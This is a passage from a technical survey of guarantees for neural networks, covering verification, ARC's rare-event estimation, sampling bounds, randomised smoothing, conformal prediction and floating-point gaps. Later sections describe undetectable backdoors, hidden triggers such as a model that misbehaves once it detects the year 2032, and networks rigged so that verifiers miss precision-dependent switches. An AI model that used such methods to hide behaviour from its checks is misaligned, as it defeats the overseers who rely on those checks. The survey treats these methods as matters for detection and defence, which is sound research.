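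The recipe bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time. If a layer can multiply an error by at most K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. This is the compounding problem again. The bound for a whole model is vacuous with current crosscoders, but the bound within a single feedforward layer can be non-vacuous.

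Much of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof would be simple if each neuron responded to only one feature, because we could calculate each feature's effect separately. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a typical neuron. Penalizing the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

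The researchers then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer. With a crosscoder trained using the penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty therefore makes the features easier to analyse separately, but it hasn't yet led to a useful proof about a whole language model.

### Proving that a circuit is enough

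Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. They usually fix the other parts at constant values and check that the circuit still gives nearly the same output on some sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof that covers every input in a box.

The method combines the circuit and the full network into one network, as Xiang and Shao did with reduced controllers. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance everywhere in the box. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit is still close enough to the full network.

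The table compares this with the same search using sample inputs. The components are single neurons for the handwritten digit task and convolutional filters for the other tasks. "Robust" means the circuit stays within the tolerance over the whole box.

| Task | Circuit size, samples | Robust | Circuit size, proof | Robust | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
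| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The search with samples took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the box. The search with proofs gets 100% by construction, because it rejects any removal it can't prove safe. The more interesting result is that its circuits were only slightly larger than those found with samples.

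Another weakness of ordinary circuit tests is that they hold the rest of the network at constant values. Setting those parts to zero, for example, may create a situation that never occurs in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, in which the circuit receives a fixed input while the other parts take any values they could have on inputs in the box. Depending on the task, only 33% to 63% of circuits found by fixing the other parts at zero or at their average values passed this test.

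Removing one component at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose three components output the bits p, q and q, and the network reports whether their sum is odd. The two copies of q cancel, so the answer is always p. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if adding components can never break a working circuit. Requiring both guarantees together ensures this, as long as the second covers at least the same inputs as the first and some technical conditions hold.

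In a compact proof, an explanation reduces the work of verifying a network, whereas here the verifier does extra work to check an explanation. It has to analyse the full network alongside the circuit, so the method has the same limits as verification, and the experiments use small image networks and small boxes.

### Presuming that errors are unrelated

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating what typically happens, instead of proving what happens in the worst case, might avoid compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has worked on this idea since at least 2022. ARC starts from the presumption of independence. It treats two quantities as unrelated unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise, then revises the estimate to include that reason. In the earlier example, this would give an error of about 0.3 instead of 300.

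Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives an example from cryptography. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Nobody can try all 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any produces all zeros. But if each output behaves like 256 independent coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 63%. This estimate is reasonable, but it doesn't prove whether such an input exists.

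Estimates like this differ from sampling in how they treat unseen cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difference with a function that is +1 for numbers with an even count of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over the first 2^30 numbers. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40. Sampling would give an estimate of 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble those checked. ARC's estimator treats the unchecked values as averaging zero and unrelated to the checked ones, so it divides 40 by 2^30 and gets about 0.00000004.

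Avoiding the sampler's assumption matters because a dangerous model might behave well on every input anyone tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the weights, even if nobody has observed it.

Knowing the structure of a rare event can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The event has a probability of 10^−18, so observing it directly would take about 10^18 samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

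In the same example, the heuristic estimate could be far too low. If the three conditions had a hidden common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a connection, but a heuristic estimate accounts for it only if someone has found it. The estimate can be too high or too low, and it comes with no certificate that another person could check.

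### Estimates without running the network

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates a ReLU network's average output without running it on any input. The method resembles bound propagation, but it carries forward a description of each layer's probability distribution instead of a set containing every possible value.

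The example network shows the first step. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, instead of lying in the square. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are also Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 2. If z has this distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√π, or about 0.564, so the average of y is exactly 2/√π, or about 1.128.

In a deeper network, the next layer's inputs are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first two orders give the averages, variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. Tracking more orders usually gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

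For networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the team proved that the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same average error, if the required error is small enough. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. But it often took longer to run than sampling because the team hadn't optimised the code for the hardware.

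The advantage was larger for rare outputs. N samples give almost no information about events with a probability far below 1/N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. In the best cases, the arithmetic needed for one million samples would therefore be enough to estimate a probability of one in 100 million.

The theorem limits the average error over random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network. The method also doesn't yet work on trained networks. Training creates specific relationships between neurons, and the method may drop the ones that matter. ARC hopes to supply the missing relationships as "advice", updated at each step of training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

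Another obstacle is that a network's structure could be hidden in its weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC proposes tracking the structure as it forms during training, before it can be hidden.

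### Rare outputs of trained language models

Experiments on small trained transformers show that these methods still need improvement. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared two ways of estimating how likely a rare output is. One fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates from it. The other, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. In two sets of results covering eight kinds of text, importance sampling had average error scores of 2.2 to 3.3, where lower is better. The best extrapolation method scored 3.8 and 4.9, and a baseline that always gave the same estimate scored 6.5 and 6.9.

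Importance sampling still depends on finding an input that triggers the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the sampling often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero. The extrapolation method tends to overestimate rare events instead. It transforms the internal values so that they are uncorrelated, then treats them as independent, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x² completely. The presumption of independence fails in a real model, which makes the estimates less accurate.

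The 2026 study instead divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. It scores each input by how close the model comes to the rare output, then estimates the chance of reaching each score level given that the input has reached the one before. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which is common enough to measure. This works best when the score rises gradually towards the rare output. A secret trigger phrase that has no effect until every word is in place would provide no intermediate levels to measure.

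## Guarantees from random samples

A developer who can run a network and recognise a failure can get a probabilistic guarantee without a verifier, a reduced model or any understanding of the weights. The guarantee bounds how often the network fails but does not rule failures out.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be below δ. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

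p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. It takes about 460 clean tests to bound the failure rate at 1%, and about 4.6 million to bound it at one in a million. The disagreement bounds for surrogates use the same calculation when the two models never disagree in the tests. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of tests, while lowering the failure rate bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many.

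If some tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, gives the corresponding limits. At 99% confidence, one failure in n tests raises the upper limit from 4.6/n to about 6.6/n, and three failures raise it to about 10/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this interval to the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer. When no sampled answer is harmful, the lower limit is zero, so the test can't show whether the model ever gives one.

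A developer who tests many versions and keeps one that passes needs more samples, because a bad version might pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the exact form of the bound, 1 − (δ/L)^(1/n), which divides δ by L to allow for L bounds at once. With 100 candidates, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 9.2 million tests without a failure, compared with 4.6 million for a single version.

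The formula does not include the size of the network or the number of inputs, because the argument uses only whether each test passed. So 4.6 million tests are enough for both a five-input network and a language model, although the language model takes much longer to run.

Sampling can also extend a verifier's results from single prompts to a distribution with too many prompts to enumerate. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that bounds a language model's behaviour on one prompt at a time. It checks 300 random prompts and applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number found risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models.

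### What the bound assumes

The first assumption is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states this assumption for a judge, a model that monitors another model's answers. The guarantee holds only if the monitored model's weights, system prompt and method of choosing words, and the distribution of user prompts, all stay the same after certification.

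The error from a change of distribution can be large. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only if their stated confidence is above a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 20%. When the researchers chose thresholds on the ARC question set and used them on TruthfulQA, the error rate was almost 50% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 21.3% for Qwen2.5 14B. The effect of a change of distribution is therefore hard to predict.

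The bound also assumes that nobody is searching for failures. The example network with the narrow spike would almost certainly pass a million random tests, and the resulting bound on its failure rate would be correct. But anyone who knew where the spike was could make the network fail every time.

Even without an attacker, a small failure rate adds up. At one failure in a million, a system used a billion times would fail about a thousand times. To keep the expected number of failures in N uses down to one, a tester must run about 4.6N tests without a failure. For a 99% chance of no failures at all in those uses, the number rises to about 460N. Estimates based on a network's internal structure, discussed in the previous section, aim to estimate lower failure rates with fewer samples but lack this guarantee.

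### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids relying on random inputs by adding random noise to each input. Its guarantee therefore holds even for an input that an attacker has chosen. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version:

1. Make 100 copies of the image x, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Run the network on each copy and note the most common label.
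2. Make a much larger batch of new noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label.
4. If p is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise return the label with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one value from black to white or change 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each.

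The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can't change much if r is small. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote falls fastest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the move, separates the copies that get the label from those that don't. In that case, the label's share falls from p to

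Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof makes no assumption about the network, so the method works with any architecture. Knowing only p, one cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The smoothed classifier returns the label that noisy copies of an input are most likely to get. Suppose the example network with the spike labels each point by whether y exceeds 2.5. It labels points on the spike "yes", but if σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies of such a point land outside the spike, so the smoothed classifier labels it "no". A certificate around that point would be valid for the smoothed classifier even though the original network gives the opposite label.

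A developer therefore has to deploy the vote itself, which means running the network many times for each answer. For predictions without a certificate, Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per photograph. When a finite vote is too close, the program abstains. An attacker can cause this by altering an image so that the two leading labels are almost tied, even within the certified radius.

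### Noise, dimension and current results

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. Even if all n copies get the same label, the zero-failure bound keeps p slightly below 1, so with 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the radius can't exceed 3.2σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 57% at radius 0.5 but 0% at radius 1. With σ = 1, the figures were 32% and 19%.

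Their own method uses one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and another to classify the image. The certificate is valid only where the choice of σ stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. After further training, the method certified 45% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2. It is a compromise, since the classifier with σ = 0.25 did better at radius 0.5.

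Smoothing has become much more accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. They then train the classifier on cases where the diffusion model misjudges the noise. The table uses the best noise level for each radius. Its last column shows how much every pixel value in an image with 150,528 values could change at once before the total change reached the radius.

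| Radius | Certified in 2019 | Certified in 2025 | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | 0.3 brightness levels |
| 1 | 37% | 64% | 0.7 brightness levels |
| 2 | 19% | 40% | 1.3 brightness levels |
| 3 | 12% | 29% | 2.0 brightness levels |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 test images, so each could be off by several percentage points. The best earlier method that used a diffusion model certified 68% of the same images at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.

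The last column shows how smoothing weakens in high dimension. Changing each of d input values by ε moves the input a distance of ε√d, so a fixed radius allows all the values to change by only radius/√d each. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that a wide class of other noise distributions can't improve on this rate.

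The Euclidean radius has to shrink with dimension only if σ does. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that even this radius shrinks with dimension, citing a bound that contains the factor 1/√d. But the bound's other factor grows with the length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the two factors cancel if σ is fixed. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of the same photograph stay recognisable with more noise, so σ can often rise with resolution.

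CIFAR-10 results allow a comparison between smoothing and the verifiers and certified training described earlier. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.44 contains every change of up to 2/255 per value. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 63% of images at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, close to the 66% for the best certified network at 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified only 9% of images at 1.75, while certified training and SortNet reached 35 to 40% at 8/255. Smoothing therefore seems competitive for small boxes but much weaker for larger ones, although it also covers many changes outside the box.

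Smoothing can also issue a false certificate, usually with a chance of at most 0.1% per image. *LipNeXt* (2026), which instead develops large networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, argues that this chance is too high where a guarantee must be absolute. Reducing it requires more copies of each image, and smoothing is already slow. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds for their own method.

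*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the runs with a formula that approximates how noise affects the network's scores. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the method samples from the approximation, so the confidence bound on those samples doesn't by itself account for the approximation's errors.

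*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate to predict the result of the vote from the original image, so that one run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 runs of the network. Since the surrogate may overestimate the winning label's share of the vote, *RRISE* subtracts a safety margin calculated with conformal prediction. On four image datasets, the share of images classified correctly with a positive certified radius was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing at the same confidence level. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

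### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction. Suppose a network predicts aircraft braking distances, and engineers know the true distances for 99 landings not used in training. They sort the network's 99 errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 40 metres. For the next landing, they report the prediction plus or minus 40 metres.

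This range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90% if the 100 landings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error then has an equal chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. In general, if C(X) is the range or set of answers reported for input X, and Y is the true answer, the guarantee is

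P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) states the theorem in this form. The theorem doesn't require an accurate network, but a poor network will produce wide ranges that may be useless. It is also impractical for very rare failures, because a finite range with a one-in-a-million chance of error needs at least 999,999 calibration examples.

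The probability is an average over inputs. If 80% of landings are on dry runways and the range always works there, it could work for only half of the landings on wet runways and still reach 90% overall. A stronger guarantee would require 90% for each input x separately:

P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. As an intermediate option, engineers could calibrate wet landings separately, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this idea to larger collections of groups chosen in advance. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unusual set could make the ranges fail on nearly all future inputs (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*,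 2024).

The guarantee can break when conditions change. If 80% of landings were on wet runways instead of 20%, the same ranges would work only 60% of the time, even though the network and the physics hadn't changed. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that such shifts can cause severe failures. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that mild departures from exchangeability, such as those from gradual drift, reduce coverage only slightly for a version of the method that can give some examples more weight.

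Park and colleagues apply the method to the surrogate's overestimates. On a set of calibration images, they use sampling to find a lower bound on each label's true vote share, then subtract that bound from the surrogate's prediction. They choose a margin c large enough to cover most of these differences. If the surrogate predicts a share q for a new image, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − c). Their main results use 75% confidence, compared with 99.9% in most smoothing results, so the radius could be too large for up to a quarter of images.

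The surrogate also protects less well against attackers than ordinary smoothing does. Ordinary smoothing draws new noise after the attacker has chosen an image, so its confidence level holds for that image. The surrogate's confidence level holds only for images drawn at random, so an attacker could look for one on which the surrogate overestimates the vote by more than c.

### What testing from outside cannot find

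Sampling is weakest when whoever made the network may have hidden something in it. Suppose a network behaves safely unless its input contains one particular string of 128 random bits. A tester who tried a billion strings per second for the age of the universe would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it. The network would match a safe one on every feasible test, but someone who knew the string could trigger the hidden behaviour.

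*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network's maker can hide behaviour that no feasible outside test will reveal, and in some cases even inspecting the weights won't reveal it.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an easier task than searching a whole network for hidden behaviour. The defender receives the network's full description and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. In one defence, the defender trains new models on small random samples of the network's answers. A small sample will probably contain no altered answers, so the new models should predict what the unaltered network would have done. If most of them disagree with the network on the input, the defender rejects that input.

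With unlimited computation, defence works if the altered share of inputs is small compared with 1/V, where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of the given kind can label in every possible way. With realistic computation, it works for functions that are easy to learn from examples. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every function that a computer can evaluate quickly. The positive results also require the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose it freely would have too great an advantage.

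Whether a defender can detect hidden behaviour depends largely on how the attacker hid it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a network only through false labels in its training data. If training can teach the network to recognise the triggers from those labels, a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise them too, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could learn every hidden rule that worked for the attacker. However, the defender needs examples of triggers to begin with, and random testing is unlikely to supply them. The result also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly.

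A defender can sometimes remove hidden behaviour without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do this for a given input by combining the network's answers at random inputs that may be far from it. Smoothing isn't enough because it relies on noisy copies near the input, and a malicious maker can corrupt the network's answers throughout that neighbourhood.

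Suppose a network f should multiply whole numbers by 3 modulo 1,000 but is wrong on 1% of the 1,000 possible inputs. For any x, the defender can pick a random number r from 0 to 999 and compute f(x + r) − f(r), with all arithmetic modulo 1,000. Each input to f is random on its own, so both answers are right at least 98% of the time. When both are right, their difference is the correct answer for x. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if an attacker chose x. Goldwasser and colleagues prove related results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of true-or-false inputs. Classifying photographs has no known rule of this kind, because the labels of two random pictures don't determine the label of a third.

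## Gaps between the proof and the running program

Most verifiers prove claims about an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network usually runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of digits. The two can give different outputs for the same input, so a claim proved about the idealised network can be false of the program.

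### How rounding breaks a true claim

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^−23 apart, or about 0.00000012. The gap is half as wide between 1/2 and 1, and twice as wide between 2 and 4. When an exact result falls between two of these numbers, the computer rounds to the nearer one, or in a tie, to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

Suppose the example network had an output bias of −2, so that it computed h1 + h2 − 2. In real arithmetic this never exceeds 0. Let u stand for 2^−24 and take the input x1 = 1, x2 = 3u:

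- x1 + x2 is 1 + 3u, which is a tie and rounds to h1 = 1 + 4u.
- x1 − x2 is 1 − 3u, which the format can store exactly, so h2 = 1 − 3u.
- If the program adds h1 and h2 first, the sum 2 + u rounds to 2, and the output is 0.
- If it adds −2 to h1 first, it gets −1 + 4u, and adding h2 then gives u, or about 0.00000006.

The claim holds in one order and fails in the other. An error this small can't affect the original claim, y ≤ 2.5, which holds with a margin of 0.5. Such an error matters when the margin is close to zero or when later layers magnify it.

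Developers often don't control the order in which a program adds numbers. It can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

Rounding can also break a property of a single activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. At the second point, 1 + x rounds up, which makes the quotient slightly too small.

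### Networks built to exploit the gap

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented a search for adversarial images that expose this unsoundness in complete verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) went further by hiding neurons in the network whose output depends on how the machine does arithmetic. One such neuron computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding removes the 1, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The rest of the network can therefore behave differently at each precision. The output of other hidden neurons depends on the order of addition.

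The researchers added these switches to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier got 98.11% of test images right when the switch was in its harmless state and 0.11% when it wasn't. With one of the order switches, accuracy was 0.11% when the program handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten, on the same GPU and software library.

They then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of the three order switches, although the researchers never saw that order switch trigger in the environments they tested. All ten caught the easiest order switch.

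These attacks require someone who can set the weights and knows where the network will run. They provide little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary trained network. But a buyer who verifies a supplier's network can't rely on the result if the supplier might be malicious.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the idealised network, because it is a complicated program and may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list the answers that the 2026 competition penalised in its main track:

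| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Almost every benchmark it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifier, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifier |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

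The totals combine false answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's total of 94 doesn't mean it produced 94 false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox uses sampling to search for the output's extremes and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition credited it with 204 proofs. It received credit for nine proofs on the image generators, one more than either of the top two tools.

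Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU takes 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable by construction and half not, and translates them into networks, so the right answers are known in advance. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) hide counterexamples in trained networks. They choose a random point near the edge of each input box and train the network to get that point wrong by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. They keep only the counterexamples that are not found by a much stronger attack, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each.

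The first version had 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, and it exposed bugs. On two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each group of neighbouring values with its mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported false claims as proven. Both used a library that assumed the groups never overlap. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 90 to 100% of the false claims about vision transformers as proven. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside solver, but nobody established the cause.

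Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark at the 2023 competition, but the organisers later found those results unsound. The 2026 contest used a benchmark of the same kind, which is another reason to be cautious about ACT's 200 proofs there.

Hidden counterexamples work best when developers don't know which claims are false. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample, so a tool could have scored perfectly on them without attempting a proof. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary problems to prevent this. Even a tool that passes such a test may have a bug that affects only layers or sizes the benchmark doesn't contain.

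### When a counterexample is almost a counterexample

Checking a counterexample only requires running the network, but when the output is close to a boundary, two correct programs can disagree about whether it violates the claim. Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting small violations of the specification, but that can change the property being checked.

The claim y ≤ 2.00005 is true on the example square, because the maximum there is 2. If the judges allow inputs to exceed their limits by 0.0001, a tool can submit the point (1.0001, 0), where y is 2.0002, as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the original claim while another refuted the relaxed one, and both answers would count as correct.

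In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran it through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on a CPU, and compared the result with the original output condition. If the output missed the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers could not use its answer to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. For example, the point (1, 0) gives y = 2, which falls 0.00005 short of violating the claim, so a tool that submitted this point and a tool that proved the claim would both get full points.

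The rule therefore still rewards contradictory answers in close cases, but a near miss can no longer count against a valid proof. The rule also makes the judgement repeatable, though it can't determine which answer is right in real arithmetic, because ONNX Runtime rounds too.

### Making the proof cover the rounding

The usual precaution is outward rounding. Whenever the verifier computes a range, it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the range always contains the true real-number result. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds computed this way also contain the deployed program's output if the verifier uses the same precision as the program and adds in the same fixed order. The bounds may miss that output if the verifier doesn't know the program's precision or order of addition.

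A verifier's range can exclude the program's actual output if the two add the same numbers in different orders. For example, suppose a verifier adds a neuron's inputs as 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24. Every step is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, so outward rounding gives a range containing only 512. A program that adds 2^24 first, then the ones, then −2^24 returns 0, because rounding removes each 1 as it is added. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic also gets 512, so it misses this output too. The researchers suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general.

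A verifier can avoid that search by using a looser bound. When a program adds n numbers in any order, rounding changes the result by at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values. For the neuron above, this allowance is about 1,026, so the range would include 0 and the verifier would not reach a false conclusion. For a more typical neuron with 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the allowance is about 0.006. But these allowances grow from layer to layer, like the worst-case errors in earlier sections, and proofs with thin margins would fail. The allowance must also be set for the lowest precision the program might use, since 16-bit arithmetic would make it thousands of times larger.

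Another remedy is to use a network that computes only with small whole numbers. This avoids the problem because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, if the totals stay within the range the computer can store. However, converting an existing network to this form changes its outputs and may reduce its accuracy. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

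The most direct approach is to verify the program's code, including every rounding step. General software verifiers can already analyse floating-point programs, so Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 short C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The right answer was known for each program. For functions of one variable, the team found it by running all roughly four billion 32-bit inputs.

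On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so roughly one in five definite answers was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Part of the difficulty is that the C language doesn't fix exactly how functions such as the exponential round their results, but giving the tools explicit code for these functions barely helped. The tools may improve, since most did much better within a year of the benchmark's first release in 2023. For now, developers have to choose between verifiers that handle large networks but usually ignore rounding in the deployed program, and verifiers that model rounding but handle only very small pieces of a network.

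### Proofs that another program can check

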